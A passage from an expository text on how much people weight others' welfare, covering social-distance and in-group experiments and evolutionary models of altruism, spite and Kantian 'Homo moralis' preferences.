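with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that old contacts gradually fade. Let the length of the link between them be $\mathrm{aff}^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is positive, and let the distance between any two people be the length of the shortest chain of links connecting them. The weight is $\lambda$ raised to the power of that distance.

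Suppose $\alpha = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. If Ana has an affinity of 4 to her brother, the link between them has a length of 0.5 and her weight on him is 0.5. If he has an affinity of 4 to a friend, Ana's weight on that friend is 0.25, even if she has never met him. If Ana and her brother lose touch, her affinity to him halves about every 69 weeks, and after 138 weeks her weight on him falls to 0.25. Lengths add up along a chain, so weights multiply, as they did for friends of friends when concern was utility-based. But this rule uses only the shortest chain, and nobody in it reacts to anyone else's utility, so there is no feedback that has to converge.

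### Matching on attributes

Two people can be in constant contact without being at all alike. Shafee (2009), in *Interactions Among Agent Variables and Evolution of Social Clusters*, starts from likeness instead. Each person is a list of attributes, such as tastes, beliefs, skills and inherited traits, and each attribute is in one of several states. The mathematics comes from spin glasses, magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms tend to line up and others to point in opposite directions:

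$$H = -\sum J_{ij}^{ab}\, s_i^a s_j^b - \sum h^a s_i^a$$

Here $s_i^a$ is the state of attribute $a$ in person $i$, $J_{ij}^{ab}$ is how strongly attribute $a$ of person $i$ and attribute $b$ of person $j$ affect each other, and $h^a$ is the influence of the environment. Lower energy $H$ corresponds to higher utility, so people whose attributes match are better off together.

The term "corrected utility" comes from this model. It is a person's own utility "modified by a weighted utility of an affinity group", which Shafee writes as a series:

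$$U = U_0 + \sum_{n \ge 1} a_{n-1}\,U_n$$

$U_0$ is the person's utility in isolation, $U_1$ comes from an affiliation with one other person, $U_2$ comes from interactions among three people, and so on. Ordinary economics includes only $U_0$. When a later term outweighs $U_0$, a person may make sacrifices that look irrational to others.

The series doesn't specify how to turn a list of attributes into a weight on a particular person. A minimal rule would add up the importance Ana attaches to each attribute she shares with that person. Suppose she attaches 0.3 to religion, 0.15 to home town and 0.05 to football team. The rule then reproduces her original weights of 0.5 for her brother, 0.2 for a colleague and 0.05 for a stranger if her brother shares all three attributes, the colleague shares her home town and football team, and the stranger shares only her football team.

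| Person | Attributes shared with Ana | Weight if differences count for nothing | Weight if differences subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Religion, home town, team | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colleague | Home town, team | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Stranger | Team | 0.05 | −0.4 |

The last column is closer to the physics, where a mismatch raises the energy by as much as a match lowers it. In that version, Ana would pay to harm the stranger. Experiments can measure whether people are hostile to those who differ from them or only indifferent.

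Perceived affinity may be one-sided. Each attribute has an actual state and a state that others believe it has. If Ana wrongly thinks her colleague shares her religion, she gives him a weight of 0.5 and will give up 3 so that he gains 10. He knows their religions differ, so he gives her a weight of 0.2 and would not do the same for her.

The importance of an attribute can also change. Shafee describes tribes that joined forces against a colonial power and split along the old lines once the common enemy had gone. An earlier paper, Shafee (2008), *Interacting Agents in Social Networks*, describes an extended idea of "self" that weakens as others have less in common with the person or are further away. It also concedes that a realistic system has so many parameters that one would nearly always have to simplify it. This is a serious weakness, because a modeller who can freely choose the attributes,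 their importance and what people believe about them can fit almost any pattern of friendship or hostility after the fact.

### Adding up a large population

Ana's small weights on seven strangers were enough to make her give up 3 for them as a group. In a large population, small weights can add up to outweigh everything else. Suppose she has 10 friends, each friend has 10 friends who are new to her, and so on, so there are $10^d$ people at distance $d$. If each has a weight of $\lambda^d$, their combined weight is $(10\lambda)^d$.

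With $\lambda = 0.05$, the rings of people count for 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. These add up to 1, so Ana cares as much about everyone else combined as about herself. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the rings count for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit if the population is endless. If the number of people grows by a factor of $C$ at each step, total concern stays finite only when $\lambda$ is below $1/C$.

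The condition matters even though the actual population is finite. Ten rings hold about 11 billion people. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their weights add up to 2,046, and half of that total comes from the outermost ring, where each person's weight is about one ten-millionth. Utility-based concern has a stricter condition. If everyone's network looks like Ana's, the weights must add up to less than 1 for the utilities to settle, so $\lambda = 0.05$ is just too high, but $\lambda = 0.04$ works because the total is two thirds.

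A weight proportional to $1/d$ fails the condition badly, since going from distance 1 to distance 2 halves the weight but multiplies the number of people by ten. The ranking formula fails narrowly. Each rank adds only one person, but the sum of $1/(1+kN)$ still grows without limit. With $k = 0.05$ and $w_0 = 1$, the closest 100 people have a total weight of about 35, and 8 billion people have a total of about 396. Everyone outside Ana's closest hundred would together count ten times as much as those inside it. Few people behave this way, which is a reason not to extend a formula fitted to a hundred acquaintances to all of humanity.

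### Social discounting

That formula comes from psychology. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how much money people would forgo so that someone else would get 75 dollars. If private utility equals money, dividing the answer by 75 gives the weight directly, so someone who would give up 30 dollars has a weight of 0.4. In tasks of this kind, position 1 stands for the closest person in the respondent's life, such as a spouse or child, and position 100 for a stranger or near-stranger. The amount people would forgo fell with the position $N$ along a hyperbola,

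$$v = \frac{V}{1+kN}$$

where $V$ is the undiscounted amount.

Psychologists had already used this curve to describe how people value delayed rewards. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* (2019) notes that it fitted Jones and Rachlin's data better than an exponential, $Ve^{-kN}$. The two curves differ greatly for strangers. With a $k$ of 0.05, the hyperbola leaves person 100 with a sixth of the undiscounted amount, while the exponential leaves less than 1 per cent. Concern drops quickly among a person's closest ties and then levels off.

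A Chinese study, *What Makes You Generous?*, fitted the hyperbola separately for people who grew up in the countryside and people who grew up in cities. The table gives the amounts the fitted curves predict, in the study's money units.

| Position of recipient | Rural upbringing ($k = 0.044$) | Urban upbringing ($k = 0.074$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 134 |
| 10 | 92 | 83 |
| 50 | 41 | 31 |
| 100 | 24 | 17 |

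Generosity falls to half its undiscounted level at about the 23rd person in the rural group and between the 13th and 14th in the urban group. The groups differed statistically significantly in $k$ but not in $V$, so the higher urban figure for position 1 is weak evidence of a real difference.

People might be more generous with hypothetical money than with real money, because giving it away costs them nothing. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) compared the two in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* and found curves of the same shape, with no significant difference in steepness. They point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

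Giving each person a single weight raises larger problems. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* confirms an earlier finding that the curve is less steep for small sums, so how much more Ana counts a friend than a stranger depends on how much money is at stake. Kinship also has its own effect. In Rachlin and Jones (2008), *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, people gave up significantly more for a relative than for a non-relative at the same social distance.

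When other people's outcomes are weighted below one's own, the formula wrongly predicts that people will prefer a stranger to suffer in their place. *Social discounting of pain* cites experiments in which participants accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again, and others in which they paid more to relieve another participant's pain than their own. In the weighted sum, a stranger's pain then has a weight above 1, while the same stranger's money has a weight well below 1.

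The steepness of the curve also varies between people as one would expect if it measures concern. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (2025) found that the decline was 0.91 standard deviations steeper among people high in psychopathy, and gentler among older people. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023) found that people who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life valued the welfare of distant others unusually highly. The results for autistic people conflict. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* (2025) describes two earlier studies in which autistic adults were as generous to friends as other adults were and more generous to strangers, and a third in which autistic adolescents and young adults gave less to those close to them.

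Physical distance doesn't work like social distance. According to Konow, Kühl and Szech, some controlled studies have found that giving rises with physical distance, others that it falls, and others that it doesn't change.

### Friends and friends of friends

Network experiments first map who is friends with whom, rather than letting respondents decide who is close, as a ranking task does. Participants then divide money with others in the network. *The 1/d law of giving* (Goeree, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) reports dictator games played in a school network of teenage girls. Social distance was the main influence on offers, which were inversely proportional to it, so a friend's friend got about half as much as a friend.

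This law describes offers, but weights fall faster than offers as social distance grows. In the logarithmic version of the dictator game, where the share given is $w/(1+w)$, offers of 40 per cent to a friend, 20 per cent to a friend's friend and 10 per cent to someone four steps away correspond to weights of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.11. The offer to the most distant person is a quarter of the offer to the friend, while the weight on that person is a sixth of the weight on the friend.

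Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, ran two larger experiments with Harvard undergraduates. To get honest answers about friendships, they paid students whose listed friends also listed them, or who correctly answered a question about a friend's habits. In the dictator games, students divided 50 tokens with named people at various social distances. A token was worth a third as much, the same, or three times as much to the recipient as to the giver. In the helping game, a student who had $45 stated the highest price they would pay for someone else to gain $30. The computer then drew a price at random, and the student paid it only if it was no higher than their stated maximum, so students gained nothing by misstating that maximum.

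The table shows average choices when neither side would learn which decision had determined the payment.

| Choice | For a direct friend | For someone four steps away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price for a gain of 30 dollars | 12.77 dollars | 7.09 dollars | 1.8 |
| Tokens given, each worth three times as much to the recipient | 19.19 | 12.20 | 1.6 |
| Tokens given, each worth a third as much to the recipient | 8.03 | 6.15 | 1.3 |

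The helping game comes closest to measuring a weight in money. Dividing by 30 gives an average weight of 0.43 for a friend and 0.24 for a distant student. Students varied a lot, and a fifth of them wouldn't pay anything to help an unnamed partner.

Leider and colleagues estimate that students gave close friends 52 per cent more than strangers. Under a strict $1/d$ law, the ratios in the table would have been 4. The Harvard data look more like a general level of generosity plus a bonus for friends, since most of the drop comes between direct friends and friends of friends. The estimates for people two and three steps away did not differ significantly, and students were a little more generous to an unnamed partner from their dormitory than to a named friend of a friend. People who gave more to the unnamed partner also gave more to everyone else, which suggests that a person has a base level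 of altruism and adjusts it for closeness.

Neither experiment settles how far concern extends outside a school or college, since even the most distant student is a fellow student. The kind of tie also matters. In field experiments with several kinds of networks, D'Exelle found that social distance affected generosity only in friendship networks.

### In-groups and out-groups

A group label is a much weaker connection than a friendship. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues began dividing people into what psychologists call minimal groups, based on trivial differences such as which of two painters they preferred. Members never met and stayed anonymous, yet they awarded more points to their own group.

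Chen and Li (2009) used the method to estimate weights in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*. They ran 36 sessions with 566 participants, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, participants' choices between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky determined their group. They then had ten minutes to chat online with their group about who had painted two more pictures. After that, they divided tokens between pairs of other participants. When a pair included one person from each group, they gave the member of their own group roughly twice as much.

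Finally, they played two-person games taken from Charness and Rabin, in which helping the other player could cost them money. Chen and Li used these choices to estimate how much the other person's payoff counted. The table converts their figures so that one's own payoff counts as 1. The middle row comes from students who played the same games without any groups.

| Other person | Weight when ahead of them | Weight when behind them |
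|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| No groups | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Other group | 0.48 | −0.10 |

A shared preference for a painter, strengthened by a short chat, almost doubled the weight students put on someone poorer and removed their envy of someone richer. Students were also 19 percentage points more likely to reward a member of their own group for good behaviour and 13 points less likely to punish one for bad behaviour.

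Dividing the students into groups lowered their concern for outsiders more than it raised their concern for insiders. But the weight they put on a poorer outsider stayed well above zero, so they were less generous to the other group, though not hostile to it. In the attribute model, differences reduced the weight without making it negative.

Other experiments have found weaker effects, particularly when helping is costly. Chen and Li describe one in which minimal groups made no difference to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but more prominent groups did. They also cite a study of Vietnamese villages whose results don't fit a simple step, with one weight for the in-group and another for the out-group. The Khmer, a poor minority, strongly favoured their own group. The Vietnamese majority and the richer Chinese minority favoured their own when dealing with each other, but not when dealing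 with the Khmer.

Tom Lane's 2016 meta-analysis, *Discrimination in the laboratory*, finds significant discrimination between groups in only about a third of 441 results from 77 economic experiments. Discrimination was stronger between artificial groups than between nationalities or ethnic groups, and stronger still between socially or geographically separate groups. It was also much stronger when participants divided money between two other people than in any other kind of decision, which makes sense because favouring their own group then costs them nothing.

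Some people also ignore group divisions. In *Deconstructing bias in social preferences reveals groupy and not-groupy behavior* (2020), Rachel Kranton and colleagues had the same people divide money in both political and minimal groups. Some treated insiders and outsiders differently in both settings, and others did so in neither. Members of political parties were more biased than independents with the same political opinions, even in minimal groups, so their extra bias can't have come from agreeing more with their group about politics. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) found that participants were significantly more likely to be "groupy" if they came from the counties where manufacturing's share of employment had fallen most, but this comparison doesn't establish that job losses caused the difference.

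### Moral universalism

Benjamin Enke, Ricardo Rodríguez-Padilla and Florian Zimmermann measured this variation with a survey in *Moral Universalism* (2022). They asked Americans to divide hypothetical money between a stranger from their own country and a member of one of their groups, such as a neighbour or someone who shares their religion. They rated people who divided the money more equally as more universalist.

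With logarithmic private utility, people split the money in proportion to the weights they put on the two recipients. Someone who gives 35 dollars out of 100 to the stranger counts the stranger 0.54 times as much as the member of their group. The split shows only the ratio of the weights, not their size. A person who puts 0.5 on everybody and a person who puts 0.01 on everybody would both split the money equally, though only the first would give up much of their own money. Lane found that people discriminate most when it costs them nothing, so these choices probably exaggerate how differently people treat insiders and outsiders when their own money is involved.

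Enke and colleagues found that universalism is a fairly stable trait. Older people, men, the rich, the religious and people in rural areas were less universalist on average. Universalists gave less to local causes and more to global ones. They also had fewer friends, spent less time with them and felt lonelier, so weighting people more equally seems to go with weaker close ties as well as more concern for strangers. Rural Americans were less universalist, whereas in the Chinese discounting study people raised in the countryside had the flatter curve. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of rural, but the contrast is still a reason not to explain either result by rural life in general.

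Alexander Cappelen, Enke and Bertil Tungodden extended the measurement to about 64,000 people in 60 countries in *Universalism* (2025). They found wide variation within and between countries, so no single curve describes how concern falls with distance everywhere.

### Similarity or expected reciprocity?

People may favour those close to them because they expect something back. If so, the weight is partly an investment, and a model that treats it as concern will predict generosity that doesn't occur. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith defined social distance by how much reciprocity people believe an interaction involves. Bohnet and Frey (1999) argued instead that people care more about a recipient they can identify, whatever they expect in return. To separate the two explanations, they varied social distance in dictator games, where the recipient can't respond.

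For minimal groups, the case for reciprocity rests on an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari (2000). When both players in a prisoner's dilemma chose at the same time, people cooperated more with members of their own group. When people moved first and believed the other player would respond to their choice, their partner's group made no difference. Yamagishi and Kiyonari concluded that people favour their own group because they expect its members to be generous to one another, and stop relying on the group once they can influence their partner directly.

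*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, helps estimate how much expected reciprocity matters. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group. The gap was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depends on what the others do, but only 0.19 in situations such as dictator games, where it doesn't. It was also larger when both sides knew which group the other belonged to. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to account for roughly half of the favouritism in social dilemmas, if the two sets of experiments are otherwise comparable. Some favouritism remains without it, as in Chen and Li's experiment, where the weights come from players who moved last and so had nothing to gain from their partner's response.

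Altruism accounts for more of people's extra generosity to friends than the prospect of a returned favour does. Leider and colleagues compared the anonymous choices described above with choices that both sides would learn about afterwards, so that a friend could return the favour. When a token was worth more to the recipient than to the giver, the chance of a returned favour raised giving to friends relative to strangers by a further 24 per cent, about half the effect of friendship in the anonymous choices. There was no further increase when a token was worth less to the recipient.

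That pattern fits people who trade favours, because a favour that costs the giver more than it benefits the recipient leaves both worse off once the recipient repays it. It doesn't fit people who want to look generous, since a wasteful gift shows generosity just as well. When giving openly, students also gave more to people with whom they shared more friends, even at the same social distance. A recipient who shares many friends with the giver risks several friendships by not returning a favour, which makes repayment more likely.

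Recipients seem to anticipate friends' altruism well. In *What Do We Expect from Our Friends?* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009), recipients correctly predicted how much more generous friends would be than strangers, but not which individuals were generous in general.

There is less evidence that similarity itself raises the weight. People favour members of their own group even when assigned to it at random, so favouritism doesn't require any real similarity. In Goeree and colleagues' network, the girls tended to be friends with others like themselves (homophily), but demographic characteristics played only a minor role in how much they offered. At Harvard, neither gender nor living close together had a significant effect after controlling for social distance. Shared attributes may still matter a great deal by influencing who becomes friends. If so, a model that links them directly to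 the weight would attribute an effect of friendship to similarity.

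## Would natural selection favour caring about similar others?

Caring about others can lower a person's own payoff. When Ana gives up 3 so that her brother gains 10, her payoff falls by 3, even if she is glad to help him. If people with higher payoffs leave more descendants or attract more imitators, affinity weights should die out unless the people who have them get some benefit in return. Biologists found one such benefit among relatives, and economists have since asked whether it extends to people who have something other than family in common.

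### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a rare gene makes its carriers help a relative. Helping costs the carrier $c$ offspring and gives the relative $b$ more. Let $r$, their relatedness, be the probability that a carrier's relative also carries the gene. A carrier always pays $c$, and receives $b$ with probability $r$. People without the gene almost never have a relative who carries it, so they neither pay nor receive anything. The gene therefore spreads if

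$$rb > c$$

The biologist William Hamilton published this rule in 1964. For full siblings, $r$ is 1/2, because a carrier almost always inherited the rare gene from only one parent, and that parent has a 1/2 chance of passing it to each of the other children. For half-siblings, $r$ is 1/4. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Ana's weight of 0.5 on her brother gives the same threshold.

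Inclusive fitness adds up the effects of an act on the actor's own reproduction and on that of relatives, multiplying each relative's gain or loss by relatedness:

$$-c + \sum_j r_j\, b_j$$

This is the basic weighted sum, with relatedness as the weight and number of offspring as the payoff. Edgeworth had to assume a common unit for comparing individuals' payoffs, and here the number of offspring provides one.

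### From behaviour to preferences

Hamilton's rule describes which helpful acts can spread, but not what the helper wants. Clavien and Chapuisat (2015), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, explain why behaviours and preferences need separate evolutionary tests. A behavioural rule fixes what to do in one kind of situation, while a utility function leads to different actions in different situations. For example, a selfish person defects in a single prisoner's dilemma but may cooperate in a repeated one with partners who punish defection. Several utility functions can also produce the same action in a particular game. A behaviour's success in one game therefore doesn't show that any particular preference behind it would survive.

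In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, selection acts on utility functions. People inherit a utility function from their parents or learn it from others. They then meet in pairs and play a Nash equilibrium, each maximising their own corrected utility. Their payoffs, not their corrected utilities, determine how many people in the next generation have the same utility function, so a preference is stable if its carriers earn more on average than rare carriers of any other preference.

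One might expect people who simply maximise their payoffs to win this contest. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which they lose. Two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort $x$ and the other $y$, the first gets

$$\pi(x,y) = (10 + s\,y)\,x - x^2$$

with $s = -0.5$, so each person's fishing makes the other's less productive. Suppose a spiteful newcomer, with a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff, arrives in a selfish population, and people can see each other's preferences.

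| Pair | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish people | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| A spiteful and a selfish person | 4.52 and 3.87 | 16.02 and 14.98 |
| Two spiteful people | 4.44 and 4.44 | 14.81 and 14.81 |

When spiteful people are rare, they almost always meet selfish ones and earn 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that selfish people earn with each other. Spite works here as a commitment to fish more, and the spiteful person gains only because the selfish partner sees this and fishes less. If the partner had kept fishing at 4, the spiteful person would have earned only 15.7.

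### When preferences are visible

Helmut Bester and Werner Güth used this game in 1998 to ask whether altruism could be stable. They considered weights between 0 and 1. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the analysis to negative weights in 2000. The only stable weight is

$$w^* = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

The formula follows from how partners react to each other's effort. Someone with a weight of $w$ changes their effort by $s(1+w)/2$ for each extra unit of effort from the other person. A selfish person ignores this reaction and so misses a chance to influence their partner's effort. Ana's choice maximises her own payoff, allowing for her partner's reaction, if her weight equals the size of that reaction. Setting $w = s(1+w)/2$ gives the formula.

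At the lake, the stable weight is −0.2, and everyone earns 15.6, less than the 16 they would earn if all were selfish. If $s$ is 0.5 instead, each person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a team. The stable weight is then 1/3, and everyone earns 46.9, more than the 44.4 they would earn if all were selfish. Selection still does not produce full altruism, which would give everyone 50.

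Spite can also be a concern for one's rank. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *Interdependent Preference Formation*, studied people who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average. In games where people share a resource or contribute to a public good, these people always earned more than purely selfish people in the same population. In one two-person example, the person who cares about relative payoff earns 0.121 and the selfish person 0.086, although two selfish people would earn 0.111 each. This advantage could explain the origin of the dislike of being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

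Relatives have years to learn each other's preferences, so visible preferences are most plausible within families. Alger reports a general result for this case, in which the stable weight equals relatedness if one person's effort has no effect on how much the other gains from extra effort. The weight is higher than relatedness if one person's effort increases the other's gain, and lower if it reduces that gain.

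*Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull 2009; published 2010) describes a case where natural selection favours siblings caring about each other less than Hamilton's rule suggests. Each sibling chooses how hard to work, which determines the chance of a good harvest, and can share a good harvest if the other's fails. If effort were fixed, the stable weight on a sibling's welfare would be one half. But a less altruistic sibling works less, because being able to help matters less to them, and still gets help from a more altruistic sibling when their own harvest fails. This advantage lowers the stable weight below one half. The weight stays above zero because a less altruistic person's sibling is often less altruistic too and gives less help.

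In their simulations, the stable weight is lower still in harsh environments, where harvests vary more or effort achieves less. People already work hard there, so slacking off saves them more. Alger suggests that family generosity might differ between regions for similar reasons, with stronger altruism where people hunted whales together than where they farmed. This is a conjecture about the distant past, and how people shared work and food would have varied within each region too.

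### When preferences are hidden

A stranger who can't see Ana's preferences can't react to them, so spite and altruism lose their value as commitments. If people also meet at random, selfishness is stable. But people who share a preference may meet more often than they would by chance. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) shows that selection then favours a preference that looks like altruism in some games but differs sharply from it in others.

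Suppose nearly everyone chooses $x$ and a few newcomers choose $z$. Let $k$ be the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer when newcomers are very rare. Their average payoff is

$$(1-k)\,\pi(z,x) + k\,\pi(z,z)$$

The established people almost always meet one another and earn $\pi(x,x)$. Newcomers can't do better if $x$ is itself the value of $z$ that makes this expression largest. A person will make such a choice, without giving any thought to newcomers, if their utility function is

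$$U = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $y$ is the partner's choice. Alger and Weibull call this person *Homo moralis* and $k$ the degree of morality. The first term is the person's actual payoff. The second is what the payoff would be if the partner made the same choice, a test that resembles Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as you would want everyone to act. At $k = 0$ the person is selfish, and at $k = 1$ they consider only what would happen if both did the same.

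Alger and Weibull prove that this preference resists any other that leads to different behaviour, provided *Homo moralis* always has a single best reply. They also prove a partial converse, that if every kind of preference can arise, newcomers can displace any preference that leads everyone to a single choice different from the one *Homo moralis* would make. They derived the moral motive mathematically rather than assuming it at the outset.

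Bergstrom showed in 1995 that siblings in a stable population act as if they had what he called semi-Kantian preferences, with $k$ equal to one half. He studied inherited behaviour rather than preferences.

### Morality and altruism compared

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the partner cooperates, *Homo moralis* gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and $5(1-k) + k = 5 - 4k$ from defecting. When the partner defects, it gets $3k$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The table compares the resulting thresholds with those for an altruist.

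| Partner's choice | Weight at which an altruist cooperates | Degree of morality at which *Homo moralis* cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Defects | 1/4 | 1/3 |

An altruist helps a defector more readily than a cooperator, because the altruist gives up less and the partner gains more. *Homo moralis* ignores the partner's gain and considers what would happen if both made the same choice. At weights between 1/2 and 2/3, *Homo moralis* cooperates with everyone, while an altruist with the same weight still defects against a cooperator.

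These thresholds assume that each player either cooperates or defects with certainty. If players can also cooperate with some probability, a population of altruists and a population of *Homo moralis* behave the same way in this game. Both start to cooperate when the parameter passes 1/4 and always cooperate once it reaches 2/3. At 1/2, the value for siblings, both cooperate two thirds of the time.

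A hunting game also separates altruism from *Homo moralis*. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 3 to each, but catching it takes both of them. If everyone hunts hares, an altruist has no reason to switch, however much weight they put on the other's payoff, because they would lose 1 by hunting a stag alone and the other would gain nothing. Newcomers who always hunt stags and meet each other half the time would earn 1.5 on average, so they would spread. *Homo moralis* with $k = 0.5$ would already be hunting stags, since $0.5 \times 3$ is more than 1. Alger uses a version of this game to show that altruism with a weight equal to relatedness can fail to be stable where *Homo moralis* is stable.

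Morality of this kind can leave others worse off than selfishness would. In an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two people meet in a narrow lane. If one gives way, that person gets 1 and the other gets 2, but if both push on or both give way, neither gets anything. In a country where everybody pushes on, a selfish visitor gives way and the local gets 2. A visitor with $k = 1$ gives way only half the time, because that would be the best rule if both followed it, so the local gets only 1 on average.

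*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) applies these ideas to consumer purchases. A person imagines that every other consumer independently copies their choice with probability $k$. With 1,000 other consumers and a $k$ of 0.1, they judge a purchase as if about 100 people would copy it. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) connects *Homo moralis* to Berge equilibrium, in which each person's payoff is as high as the others could make it. In symmetric social dilemmas, selection leads to the cooperation that Berge equilibrium prescribes if people with the same preference meet often enough.

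However, whether Kantian reasoning survives natural selection depends on exactly what a person imagines everyone else doing. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) studies Kantians, who ask whether they would want everyone to scale their contribution up or down by the same factor. In one formulation of a public-good game, selfish players free-ride on the Kantians and earn more. In another, with a different reference point for the scaling, selfish players no longer gain by free-riding, and the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable.

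### Similarity without kinship

The value of $k$ can come from shared education as well as from genes. Suppose a business school has classes of 100 students, and a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in one class. If graduates choose a classmate as their business partner half the time, someone with the new values has a partner who shares them with probability $0.5 \times 39/99$, or about 0.2. Alger and Weibull use this example to show how homophily can sustain some morality among unrelated people, even though nobody can see anyone else's values. The effect depends on people tending to do business with those who learned their values in the same place. Choosing partners by a shared taste or accent would not have this effect if the trait had nothing to do with how values spread.

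If people can see which class a partner comes from, their morality should depend on it. $k$ rises to 39/99, or about 0.39, with a classmate and drops to zero with an outsider. Similarly, the same person can be quite moral within the family and selfish in the market. This is close to an evolutionary case for affinity weights, but it predicts indifference to outsiders rather than hostility.

Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod proposed an even simpler mechanism in 2001. In their simulation, each agent had a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent helped any other whose tag differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping reduced the helper's fitness by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Fitter agents left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes to the tag and tolerance. With three chances to help per generation, agents helped about three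 quarters of the time, even though they couldn't remember past encounters and so couldn't return favours.

Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the agents could not refuse to help someone with an identical tag, because tolerance could not go below zero. Copying soon gave many agents the same tag, and they then had to help one another. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse everyone, cooperation collapsed. The objection seriously weakens the claim that similarity alone can sustain cooperation. A tag is useful only while it predicts generosity, and a selfish agent with the right tag receives help without giving any.

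Basing help on similar preferences rather than on a tag would avoid this problem. In 2001, Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan modelled reciprocators, who are altruistic towards one another and spiteful towards selfish people. In their model, reciprocators can invade a selfish population and then resist invasion. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by describing each agent as a list of zeros and ones. The first entry makes the agent altruistic. Another makes it refuse to trade with non-altruists, and the next makes it refuse to trade with agents that would trade with non-altruists. The last makes it compare its partner's whole list with its own, so that any difference can count against the partner. A selfish agent can't pass such a test by copying a tag, but the test works only if agents can see each other's preferences.

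### Insiders, outsiders and war

In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles used simulations to explain how hostility towards outsiders could have evolved. The simulated people were either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and either tolerant or hostile ("parochial") towards outsiders. Altruists made themselves worse off to help their group, and parochial people missed out on the gains from dealing peacefully with outsiders, so each trait on its own put its carriers at a disadvantage. But hostility led to wars, and groups with more parochial altruists, who were willing to fight, tended to win them and expand. Under conditions that Choi and Bowles considered likely for early humans, neither trait would have survived alone, but the two could evolve together.

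Their account depends on how often early groups fought and how much the winners gained, both of which are hard to establish. It also shows only that concern for insiders and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together, not that one always requires the other. In *Homo Moralis*, concern for insiders is stable without any war. It predicts indifference to outsiders, which is closer to what Chen and Li found in their minimal groups, where students favoured their own group without being hostile to the other.

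Group life can also produce spite towards members of one's own group. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, model small groups with limited migration between them, like the bands of roughly 5 to 150 adults in which human ancestors probably lived. Some children stay where they were born, so members of a group are more likely to share an inherited preference, which favours morality. But group members also compete for the same food and land, so a neighbour's success can leave less room for one's own children.

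Alger and colleagues find that when payoffs have only small effects on reproduction, the stable utility function generally has three parts: the person's own payoff, the payoff they would get if others acted the same way, and a weight on the payoffs of other group members. This weight is negative if conflict between groups is unlikely, since neighbours are then mainly competitors. It rises with the risk of conflict and becomes positive above a critical level, because a successful neighbour is also an ally in war. A weighted sum of payoffs may therefore be part of what selection favours, but whether the weight on others is positive or negative depends on the group's circumstances. Cultural transmission can also favour antisocial preferences if people spread their values by competing for followers nearby.

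*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) finds a similar sudden change in an ultimatum game, where spiteful behaviour becomes stable once prejudice passes a critical level. Selection in that model acts on fixed strategies, so the result shows that prejudice can support spiteful acts, but not that a spiteful preference would survive in other games.

### What it costs to have preferences

Every result about visible preferences assumes that people respond to one another by maximising their corrected utility. Someone who puts the same effort into fishing whoever the partner is doesn't do this. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton add such people to Bester and Güth's game, and altruism or spite is then no longer the only possible outcome. People whose fixed behaviour matches what a stable altruistic or spiteful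 population already does earn just as much as everyone else in it, so selection doesn't remove them.

Thinking also takes energy. If working out a best response takes even slightly more energy than following a fixed rule, the only stable outcome in a single game is for everyone to follow the rule that selfish players would have settled on. But people face many different games, and keeping a separate rule for each one takes energy too. Using one weight that works reasonably well in all of them may take less. DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this in simulations with two games and found that altruistic or spiteful preferences took over once the energy needed for separate rules was high enough.

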